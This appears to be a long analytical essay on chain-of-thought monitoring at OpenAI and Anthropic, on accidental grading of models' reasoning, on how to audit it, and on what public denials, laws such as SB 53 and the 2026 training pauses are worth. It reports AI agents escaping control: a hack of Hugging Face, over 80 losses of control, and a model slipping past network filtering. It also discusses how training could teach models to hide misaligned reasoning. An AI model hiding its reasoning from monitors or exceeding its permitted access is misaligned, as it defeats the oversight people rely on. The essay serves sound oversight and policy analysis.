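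The practice also matters more to some developers than to others. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning when it argued that its models were safe. OpenAI does rely on it. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that during training "we depend more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring," and that monitoring works only if the model's reasoning and actions reveal unsafe behaviour.

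### Where the rule stops

Several common kinds of training can change a model's reasoning without showing it to a grader. OpenAI's wording covers them poorly.

**Grading answers that resemble reasoning.** A developer can hardly avoid grading final answers, but models don't always keep their reasoning out of them. In the Redwood Research post, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, and he thinks accidental exposure is not the main cause. Anthropic's models sometimes think in the answer, so training that changes how their answers read can also change how their reasoning reads. The September rule allows grading these answers, since the grader sees only the answer. The May sentence could be stretched to forbid penalizing misaligned reasoning that the model wrote in its answer, but OpenAI presumably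 didn't mean that.

**Training on an earlier model's transcripts.** Developers sometimes train a new model to imitate text that an older model wrote. If the older model had learned to hide something, the new one may inherit the habit. A commenter on Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's analysis added that even transcripts from a well-behaved model might teach the new one that its reasoning should look nice. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports some evidence that model-generated data can increase controllability, meaning a model's ability to shape its reasoning text deliberately.

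The May sentence is limited to RL, so it doesn't cover imitation. A rule about what graders see doesn't cover it either. "Prevent training on chain-of-thought" would cover it if OpenAI meant the phrase literally. Under a separate guideline, as IT之家 reports it, developers should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, and undo the effects if necessary. A developer can follow this guideline and still reuse transcripts.

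Long reasoning costs money, so a developer may want to reward short reasoning. A program can count the tokens without a grader reading them, so the September rule probably allows this. The May sentence does too, because the penalty applies equally to all reasoning. But a model can most easily cut the thoughts it doesn't need for the answer. Suppose a successful attempt earns 1 point and loses 0.02 points for every 1,000 tokens of reasoning. A model that writes 500 tokens about whether to cheat then scores 0.01 points less than one that cheats without comment.

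**Filtering data by its reasoning.** Suppose a model cheats successfully in 100 attempts and admits it in its reasoning in 60 of them. A developer that deletes those 60 and trains on the rest is using 40 examples of cheating that the reasoning doesn't admit. The developer hasn't lowered any model's score, so the May sentence arguably allows this. Whether the September rule also allows it depends on whether an automated filter counts as a grader. The same guidelines recommend that AI agents help clean up training datasets, so OpenAI would need to say whether those agents may use the reasoning to select transcripts.

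A better rule would forbid any training process in which changing only the reasoning in a transcript could alter the transcript's score or its chance of being used in training. This would cover both brevity and filtering, though a developer that needs to limit the length of reasoning would have to add an exception. Imitation would need a separate rule, and no rule about the reasoning text can prevent the grading of answers from affecting the reasoning.

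Redwood Research thinks it very plausible that imitation and spillover from answers affect reasoning more than the small amount of accidental grading did. It advises activists and company staff not to focus too much on accidental grading.

### When graders saw the reasoning anyway

The table lists the cases at Anthropic and OpenAI that Redwood describes in its two posts.

| Models | Share of RL exposed | Cause |
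|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | No figure given | Unclear priorities at Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | An earlier technical error |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes | A later technical error |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of attempts | A grader with access to the reasoning |
| GPT-5.4 Instant | No figure given | A grader with access to the reasoning |

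Redwood gives no dates for these errors, saying only that Anthropic's later error went unnoticed "for a long time", long enough to affect three models. A reader of the post quotes a statement that this error was confined to office tasks, tasks done through a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Redwood doesn't say how Anthropic found the error or what it changed afterwards, but argues that the company should have reworked its process after the earlier error. Redwood hopes the detector that found the past exposures at OpenAI will prevent new ones there.

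The 1.5% figure is less exact than it looks. OpenAI referred to a "portion of training" with this kind of grading, so Redwood Research could not tell how much of GPT-5.4 Thinking's RL had been affected. Redwood cautiously treated the figure as a share of all the model's RL.

OpenAI argued that the exposure had probably done little damage. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. The company also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused Redwood's reviewer.

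The remaining concern is that the training may have suppressed rare admissions. Redwood describes a hypothetical model that mentions a misaligned wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and a grader that penalizes it only in those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while its monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood's reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed such admissions. Even then, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The main loss would be evidence that the model had such goals.

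In this scenario, the grader penalises 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of attempts. (Redwood gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) If training involved ten trillion tokens, as Redwood suggests it might, that would still be 150 million tokens. OpenAI ran several experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, and all but one affected more samples than were affected in any released model. The properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood accepts that finding for those properties, but points out that rare admissions might change at a different speed under pressure.

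### An honest statement can be false

Before OpenAI disclosed its error, Redwood Research applauded the company for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. Redwood had heard that staff were putting a lot of effort into this, and OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave. The effort may well have been real, but a grader had still seen reasoning from at least two models. If OpenAI had announced at the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking that no grader had seen the model's reasoning, the statement would have been wrong, though probably sincere.

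Tests of the finished model did not reveal the mistake. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking could control only 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters, and treated this as a good sign, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The test includes tasks such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. A model can fail such tasks and still have learned from a grader to leave out one particular subject. The reassurance may also not last. The study behind the test found that one form of RL made reasoning much less controllable, but Pachocki and his colleagues reported in November that RL can make it more controllable.

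Redwood speculates that Anthropic's errors happened because many groups were probably building training tasks in parallel, any of these tasks could expose the reasoning by mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking them all. In such a company, executives can give an order and believe that staff are following it while some of the code violates it. Redwood expects these mistakes to become more likely as developers hand more of the work to AI systems.

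A developer would do better to report what it checked than to say that it complied. The claim "We ran this detector on every attempt in these training runs and found no exposure" is narrower than "graders never see the reasoning," but the developer can know whether it is true.

### Records that would reveal the error

The most useful record is the exact input each grader received, stored with the version of the reward code that produced it. Redwood Research estimates that reading 100 random inputs would probably have caught Anthropic's 8% error, if the reader knew to look for it. The chance of missing it would have been 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. Redwood thinks someone could have noticed the problem in a few hours, and could have set up a fairly reliable check on new training tasks in a couple of person-weeks.

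Reading inputs at random works badly for rarer errors. If 0.01% of inputs exposed the reasoning, reading 100 would reveal the error only about 1% of the time, and an auditor would need to read around 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding it. Reading a few inputs from every type of training task would be more efficient, because a faulty task is likely to expose the reasoning repeatedly. Redwood also suggests paying particular attention to the most influential parts of training, since the smallest of Anthropic's errors was concentrated near the end.

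Redwood also proposes an automated test. A program takes random attempts, changes only the reasoning, and has the grader score them again. If the scores change by more than the grader's normal variation, the reasoning is influencing them. The test works even when the reasoning reaches the grader by a route that nobody spotted in the code, but it can easily miss weak effects. In the GPT-5.4 case, Redwood thought that graders that could not see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differed, which could hide a 1% effect caused by seeing the reasoning.

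An auditor could use access logs to see which graders requested the reasoning. If the software withheld it by default, the auditor would have only a short list of exceptions to examine. The logs can't show whether the reasoning changed a score, but under the September rule, access alone would be a breach.

To find inherited problems, an auditor also needs data lineage, a record of which model produced each piece of training data and which later models learned from it. Without that record, a developer that discovers a fault in one model can't tell how far it has spread. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also recommends storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them later. This would help an audit of grading only if the developer stored the graders' inputs the same way.

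Outsiders have had none of these records. OpenAI treats the amount of RL it used as commercially sensitive, so Redwood had to judge the GPT-5.4 case without knowing how strong the accidental pressure had been. Some of this may change now that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, is to see relevant training data and "training intervention records" at OpenAI, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

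### What disclosure cost

Redwood thanked both companies for being open but criticized Anthropic more harshly. Anthropic disclosed first, and Redwood put "inadequate processes" in the title of its response. In the same post, it praised OpenAI, which had not yet reported any errors. OpenAI later reported its own errors, after letting Redwood comment on a draft, and received a milder review. Some of the difference is fair, since Anthropic had made the mistake repeatedly and exposed a larger share of its training. Neither post contained criticism of developers that had disclosed nothing.

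This gives a developer a reason not to look for errors. Suppose that reporting an error does the developer harm S through criticism and lost trust, and that it suffers harm L if outsiders discover an error it concealed. If the probability of discovery is q, the developer is better off reporting only when S is less than qL. With L = 10 and q = 0.05, S must be less than 0.5. A developer that never searches is safer still, because nobody can accuse it of concealing what it didn't know. Critics can improve these incentives by being lenient about a first error that a developer finds and reports itself, and by asking developers that have reported nothing whether they have searched their own training runs.

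## What a public denial is worth

When critics ask a developer whether it has broken a promise, it usually says no, and many developers that did break the promise say the same. A denial is therefore evidence that a developer kept its promise only to the extent that developers that broke theirs are less likely to issue one than those that didn't.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that you think there is a 30% chance that a company has broken its promise. Companies that kept such a promise deny a breach 95% of the time, and companies that broke it deny a breach 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 such companies, 700 kept the promise, and 665 of them deny a breach. The other 300 broke it, and 180 of them also deny a breach. So 180 of the 845 denials are false, and a denial lowers your estimate of the chance of a breach from 30% to about 21%.

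A failure to deny a breach is much more informative than a denial. Of the 155 companies that don't deny a breach, 120 broke the promise, so the chance of a breach rises to about 77%.

Now suppose a penalty for lying cuts the share of breaching companies that deny from 60% to 10%. Only 30 of the 695 denials then come from breaching companies, so a denial lowers the estimated chance of a breach to about 4%. The next table adds a case in which companies deny equally often whether or not they have breached.

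| Breaching companies that deny | Chance of a breach after a denial | Chance of a breach after no denial |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 21% | 77% |
| 10% | 4% | 89% |

The 4% figure holds only if companies know whether they have broken their promise. OpenAI didn't know for some time that its graders had seen models' reasoning, and a penalty for lying doesn't deter a company that believes it is telling the truth. If half of the companies in breach don't know it and deny it as often as innocent ones do, a denial lowers the chance of a breach only to about 19%. For denials to be stronger evidence, the penalty would also have to cover careless ones, so that companies have a reason to check before they speak.

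Repeating a denial adds very little evidence. If three spokespeople give the same answer from the same briefing, their answers count as one denial when you estimate how likely the developer is to go ahead.

### Flat denials, narrower claims, figures and silence

These figures treat all denials alike, which is too generous to most of them.

A flat denial rejects an accusation in the critics' own terms. If the denial turns out to be false, the company can claim it didn't know, but it can't easily claim it was misunderstood, so a company that knows it is guilty takes a real risk by issuing one.

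A company is safer denying a narrower claim than the one made against it, because that denial can be true even if the accusation is too. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes an exchange between Google and the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. Google had committed to re-evaluate its models whenever an update materially improved their performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The group asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further evaluations, which confirmed it was safe to launch. The spokesperson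 did not say in either answer that Google had published anything new. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model.

A developer may issue a narrow denial to avoid claiming more than it has checked, rather than to be evasive. Either way, the denial is evidence against the accusation only if the developer would be less likely to make it if the accusation were true.

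A reassuring figure can also be weak evidence. Hashim reported Jakub Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A model can be within that range with or without recurrence, so the statement was almost no evidence on whether OpenAI had used the technique.

Silence is weaker evidence of a breach when innocent companies can't speak up, as they almost always do in the table. Many can't. A developer may have signed a confidentiality agreement with a customer or a government, and lawyers routinely tell companies that face lawsuits or are preparing to sell shares to say as little as possible. Suppose such constraints silence half of all the companies that would otherwise have denied a breach, both guilty and innocent. A denial still lowers the chance of a breach to 21%, but silence raises it only to about 36%, rather than 77%.

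A party can also make its silence uninformative on purpose by refusing to answer even when the answer would be harmless. Law enforcement agencies often do this when reporters ask about investigations. But this only works if the party does it consistently. If a company denies every false rumour and declines to comment on the true ones, people can work out which rumours are true.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

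OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. Under this framework, OpenAI won't release a model with a high rating until it has put safeguards in place (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was more cautious than Altman in the safety report it issued with the model, writing that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but was treating it as if it did and "activating the associated safeguards."

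The Midas Project soon alleged that some of those safeguards were missing. OpenAI had described measures such as automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities. But Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment for models with high cybersecurity risk. These are supposed to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, points out that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

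OpenAI gave three answers, and they differ in value.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53," the California law that requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. This statement comes closest to a flat denial, but it expresses confidence in a legal conclusion and doesn't specify which safeguards OpenAI had used. Almost any company whose lawyers thought it had an arguable case would say the same, whether or not it had complied.

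OpenAI also said that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that the framework required the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), as it had explained in the safety report. OpenAI's statement is hardly evidence here, because anyone can read the framework. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read it and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. All three often criticize AI companies, so their agreement counts for less than a neutral ruling would. But OpenAI wrote the framework and could have amended it before the release. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and readers have good reason to treat a company's promises the same way.

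Finally, OpenAI said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations," and that internal experts had confirmed this. Outsiders can't check this claim, so OpenAI's word matters more here. But the claim is narrow. OpenAI conceded it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so a model could have had the ability without demonstrating it on the proxies. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

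The model's autonomy therefore matters only if OpenAI's reading is right. If a high cybersecurity rating was enough to require the extra safeguards, OpenAI released the model without safeguards it had promised, whatever the autonomy tests showed. On the published evidence, the Midas Project has the better argument about the wording, but OpenAI's reading is plausible enough to have been sincere, and OpenAI disclosed it in the safety report.

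xAI had responded similarly to a problem with its own rules. In August 2025 it published a framework that forbade deploying a model that lies more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and justified this by saying the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The score was public and xAI didn't dispute it. Like OpenAI, it argued that its rule didn't cover the case.

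### What the authorities did

California's Attorney General could have taken up the dispute, but his office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating. It appears to have announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then.

More allegations followed. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which says the company will assess each new model for four kinds of risk and give each risk a level from one to three. The Midas Project could not find these levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), which relays a Fortune report. OpenAI replied that it complied with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach. But the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, one of the four risks in the newer document. Outsiders can check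 this allegation more easily than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, since they only have to look for the levels in OpenAI's reports.

California eventually acted on a different matter. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September into the July attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and widened it with a subpoena covering other incidents. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and failed to follow its own internal policies. The complaint's front page cites California's laws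 on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack and would keep working with the Attorney General. He answered a charge of indifference but didn't address whether the earlier assurances were true. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

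Even so, the investigation produced an admission that OpenAI had not made publicly. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company withheld details of the full set of incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages. Even an innocent company has reasons to disclose as little as possible when facing a lawsuit, but it has a legal duty to answer a valid subpoena, so silence there is harder to excuse than a refusal to talk to a reporter.

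### What SB 53 forbids companies to say

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, makes some false denials unlawful. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes the law's ban on frontier developers making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm ZwillGen explains that the law also forbids large frontier developers to mislead people about whether they comply with their own frameworks. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

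A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes a false assurance is acting in good faith, but giving it without checking may not have been reasonable. The exception therefore deals fairly well with the problem of ignorance, at least on paper, because a company that never searched its records may struggle to show that a confident denial was reasonable.

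Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception during the bill's passage. The penalty applies only to large developers, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, so smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban on false statements but not to this fine.

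A $1 million penalty is trivial for a company valued at hundreds of billions of dollars. If SB 53 makes executives more careful about what they deny, it will mostly be because they fear an investigation and the internal documents it could expose.

The law also covers fewer subjects than the promises discussed so far. *California SB 53 September 2025* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, through weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes a model commits unsupervised, or a model escaping control. If a developer falsely denied that graders had seen its models' reasoning, the Attorney General could argue that the denial concerned how it manages such risks. The law probably wouldn't cover a false denial that the developer had ever promised to stay behind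 the frontier.

Under SB 53, OpenAI could face two different charges over GPT-5.3-Codex. The first is that it failed to follow its framework. OpenAI couldn't use the good-faith exception here, because the exception covers only statements, so the case would depend on what the framework required. The second is that OpenAI misled people when it said it was complying. The Attorney General would have to show that the statement was materially false or misleading, and OpenAI could reply that its reading of the framework was sincere and reasonable. A court could accept that defence and still find that OpenAI had not followed its framework.

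Companies can also promise less in the legally binding framework, which leaves fewer commitments they could be accused of breaking. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy outside the law's scope.

### Deceptive practices and statements to investors

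Older laws cover a wider range of subjects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on deceptive practices. To win a case, it has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The FTC has long applied this rule to voluntary promises about privacy. It accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it, and Facebook accepted an order in 2012 that forbade such misstatements. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. This sequence is typical because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Duball mentions an FTC probe of OpenAI and other developers in *OpenAI faces California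 DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, but any case built on a promise of restraint would have to show that consumers cared about the promise. That is much easier to argue about a chatbot's safety for children than about how a model's graders work.

States have similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI under its own deceptive practices law and accused the company of fraudulent misrepresentation, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the California Attorney General's *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* says legislators wrote it broadly enough to cover new forms of deception. The state has to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but not that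 the company intended to deceive them.

California is seeking $2,500 for each violation in its suit against OpenAI, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Each penalty is smaller than SB 53's maximum, but 400 violations would cost $1 million, and courts can count many violations if a company repeats a misleading claim. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 a violation.

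Statements to investors fall under federal securities law. Under its main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, the Securities and Exchange Commission must prove that a statement was false or misleading, that a reasonable investor would consider it important, that it was connected to the purchase or sale of securities, and that the speaker intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless. A criminal prosecutor must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that the violation was wilful. The rule applies to private companies that raise money as well as to publicly traded ones.

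In a leading case, Basic, a manufacturing company, denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, although it was. Shareholders who had sold before the merger sued. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that even preliminary talks could be material, depending on how likely the merger was and how much it would matter. It also noted that silence is misleading only if a company has a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. The law thus discourages false denials without forcing companies to speak. A similar change lowers the chance of a breach from 21% to 4% in the example.

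Expressions of confidence are harder to challenge. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. In a 2015 case about that statement, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it proves wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion, such as that its lawyers disagreed. The case concerned registration statements, the documents companies file before selling shares to the public. A company can be liable for misleading statements in them even if it didn't intend to deceive. OpenAI filed such paperwork confidentially in June 2026 (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). If it repeated there that it was confident in its compliance with SB 53, investors could ask about the basis for that confidence.

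| Law | Who must be misled | What the authorities must prove about intent |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No particular audience named | Nothing, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
| FTC Act | Reasonable consumers | Nothing |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Members of the public | Nothing |
| Rule 10b-5 | Reasonable investors | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |

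Under all of these laws, broken promises are harder to prosecute than false denials. A denial is false if the company did what it denies, but a promise is false only if the company didn't mean it when it made it, so a later change of mind doesn't make it a lie. In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld a fraud claim against a Hong Kong company that had sold an oral option on shares while secretly intending never to honour it, but the buyer had internal documents showing that intent. The disputed recollections of what Anthropic told investors fall far short of that standard.

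### The Soviet denial after Sverdlovsk

None of these laws binds a government that denies breaking a treaty. An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 near a military biological facility in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and banned developing and stockpiling such weapons. The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could consult the other side or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

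When the United States raised the outbreak in March 1980, the Soviet government blamed meat from infected animals, and it repeated that story for more than a decade. The denial was almost worthless as evidence, even when repeated, because the Soviet Union would have denied a weapons accident whether or not one had happened. It faced no penalty for lying, and the KGB had seized the hospital records.

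But the story was believable, because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and people can catch it from infected meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented their case in the United States, including evidence of damage to victims' intestines. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had studied the outbreak for years, and several of his colleagues found the account plausible. American intelligence agencies had long suspected an accident at the facility.

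The Soviet government had offered a specific explanation, so others could test it. If the anthrax came from meat, infections should start in the digestive system and cases should follow the meat's distribution. An airborne release should instead cause infections that start in the chest, with cases downwind of the source.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies despite the KGB, and showed them to Meselson's team when it visited in June 1992. All 42 cases they later published with American colleagues had the damage to chest lymph nodes that is characteristic of inhaled anthrax. Most also had intestinal damage, which explains why the evidence shown in 1988 had seemed convincing, but the infection had reached the intestines through the blood.

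The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had already told a newspaper in May 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. He had been the Communist Party's chief in the region in 1979. His admission was much stronger evidence than the earlier denials, because a Russian government had little reason to make it unless it was true, although Yeltsin did gain something from exposing the old regime. In 1994 Meselson's team published a map of where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south-east from the facility, and livestock had died of anthrax farther along the same line, in villages up to 50 kilometres away. The strip matched the wind direction on 2 April 1979.

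This evidence proved the accident but didn't quite prove a breach of the convention. The convention allows biological agents in types and quantities justified for protective or other peaceful purposes, and Meselson's team estimated that the release might have been less than a gram, which a defensive laboratory could have held. The breach became clear only when Russia acknowledged in 1992 that the Soviet Union had continued an offensive weapons programme after joining the convention.

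## Training pauses and shared limits announced in 2026

A company that announces a pause is claiming not to be doing something, which outsiders find about as hard to check as a denial. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced in 2026 that they had stopped or delayed part of their work on new models. In November, leaders of both companies proposed limits for the whole industry. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants developers to stop at a certain score, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants them to wait a number of days before using each new model to help build the next one.

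### What OpenAI stopped in the summer

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers in any task that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the tasks one by one and restarted those it considered safe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds three further restrictions:

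- For two weeks, OpenAI did no RL training on its latest models "intended for deployment".
- It put its largest planned RL run on hold, and in the meantime used smaller training runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards.
- Many tasks involving Astra stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work moved first.

OpenAI did not give the start or end date of the two-week pause. It described the pause in the past tense, so the pause may have ended before the public heard of it. The wording doesn't cover pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. It also doesn't cover RL on models that OpenAI did not plan to release, although a research model can cause trouble too, as one did in September.

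Coverage soon omitted these restrictions. The headline of Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) mentions neither RL nor deployment. A caption in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) says that OpenAI "halts frontier training", though the article correctly describes the paused run. The technology site tbreak reported that the pause covered training but not inference (running finished models). That was true for customers, but OpenAI had also stopped some inference in its own research.

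The broader wording credited OpenAI with more than it had claimed. It could also lead to unfair accusations, since someone who had read only the headlines might take evidence of pretraining in August as proof that OpenAI had lied. tbreak reports that Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called the announcement "the case for safety by press release".

### A pause "defined broadly"

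On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training was trying to identify a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to see only stored copies of web pages. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it tried and failed to use other search engines directly, then found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would not resume training that model. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*). The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses).

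It isn't clear whether "with tool-use" applies only to inference or also to training and evaluation. If it applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of these models. Otherwise, pretraining could continue, because a model doesn't need tools to learn to predict text. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) applies it only to inference, referring to "tool-based inference" alongside training and evaluation in general. Its headline doesn't mention tools. The words "defined broadly" suggest that OpenAI meant to include borderline cases, but don't specify which ones.

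The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" after 11 days. This fits the narrower reading better, since OpenAI mentioned RL instead of training in general, and "internal" suggests that customers could use its models throughout. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, the day of the incident. But OpenAI had said it decided on the wider pause only after stopping the affected run, so the wider pause may have been slightly shorter.

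OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, at least a month after it resumed training, so the release doesn't conflict with the pause. But outsiders can't use the release to judge whether the pause took place, because they don't know when OpenAI trained the model.

### Anthropic's pause and its delay

Anthropic described its own pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Training in other environments could continue. To check the pause, an outsider would have needed a list of the environments Anthropic considered higher-risk and records showing that nobody had used them during the pause.

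In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining of its next model from that month to January, by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had allowed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

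A delay is even harder to check than a pause because outsiders must compare it with a private schedule. Large projects slip for many ordinary reasons, and a company can present any such delay as caution. Anthropic told prospective investors in its listing documents that the call to slow down "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. However, Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November, so it would risk a securities case if it misled investors about a delay this important. That makes Amodei's statement better evidence, though investors can't check the original schedule either.

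### Could anyone outside see the work stop?

Anthropic itself had set a higher standard in June. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic believed a pause could hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. No credible evidence of a slowdown appears to be public for any of the 2026 pauses.

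METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Their visit may have overlapped with the two-week RL pause, but they reviewed how OpenAI monitored its agents as of 21 July, not whether its training runs had stopped. The visit ended more than a month before the September pause. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

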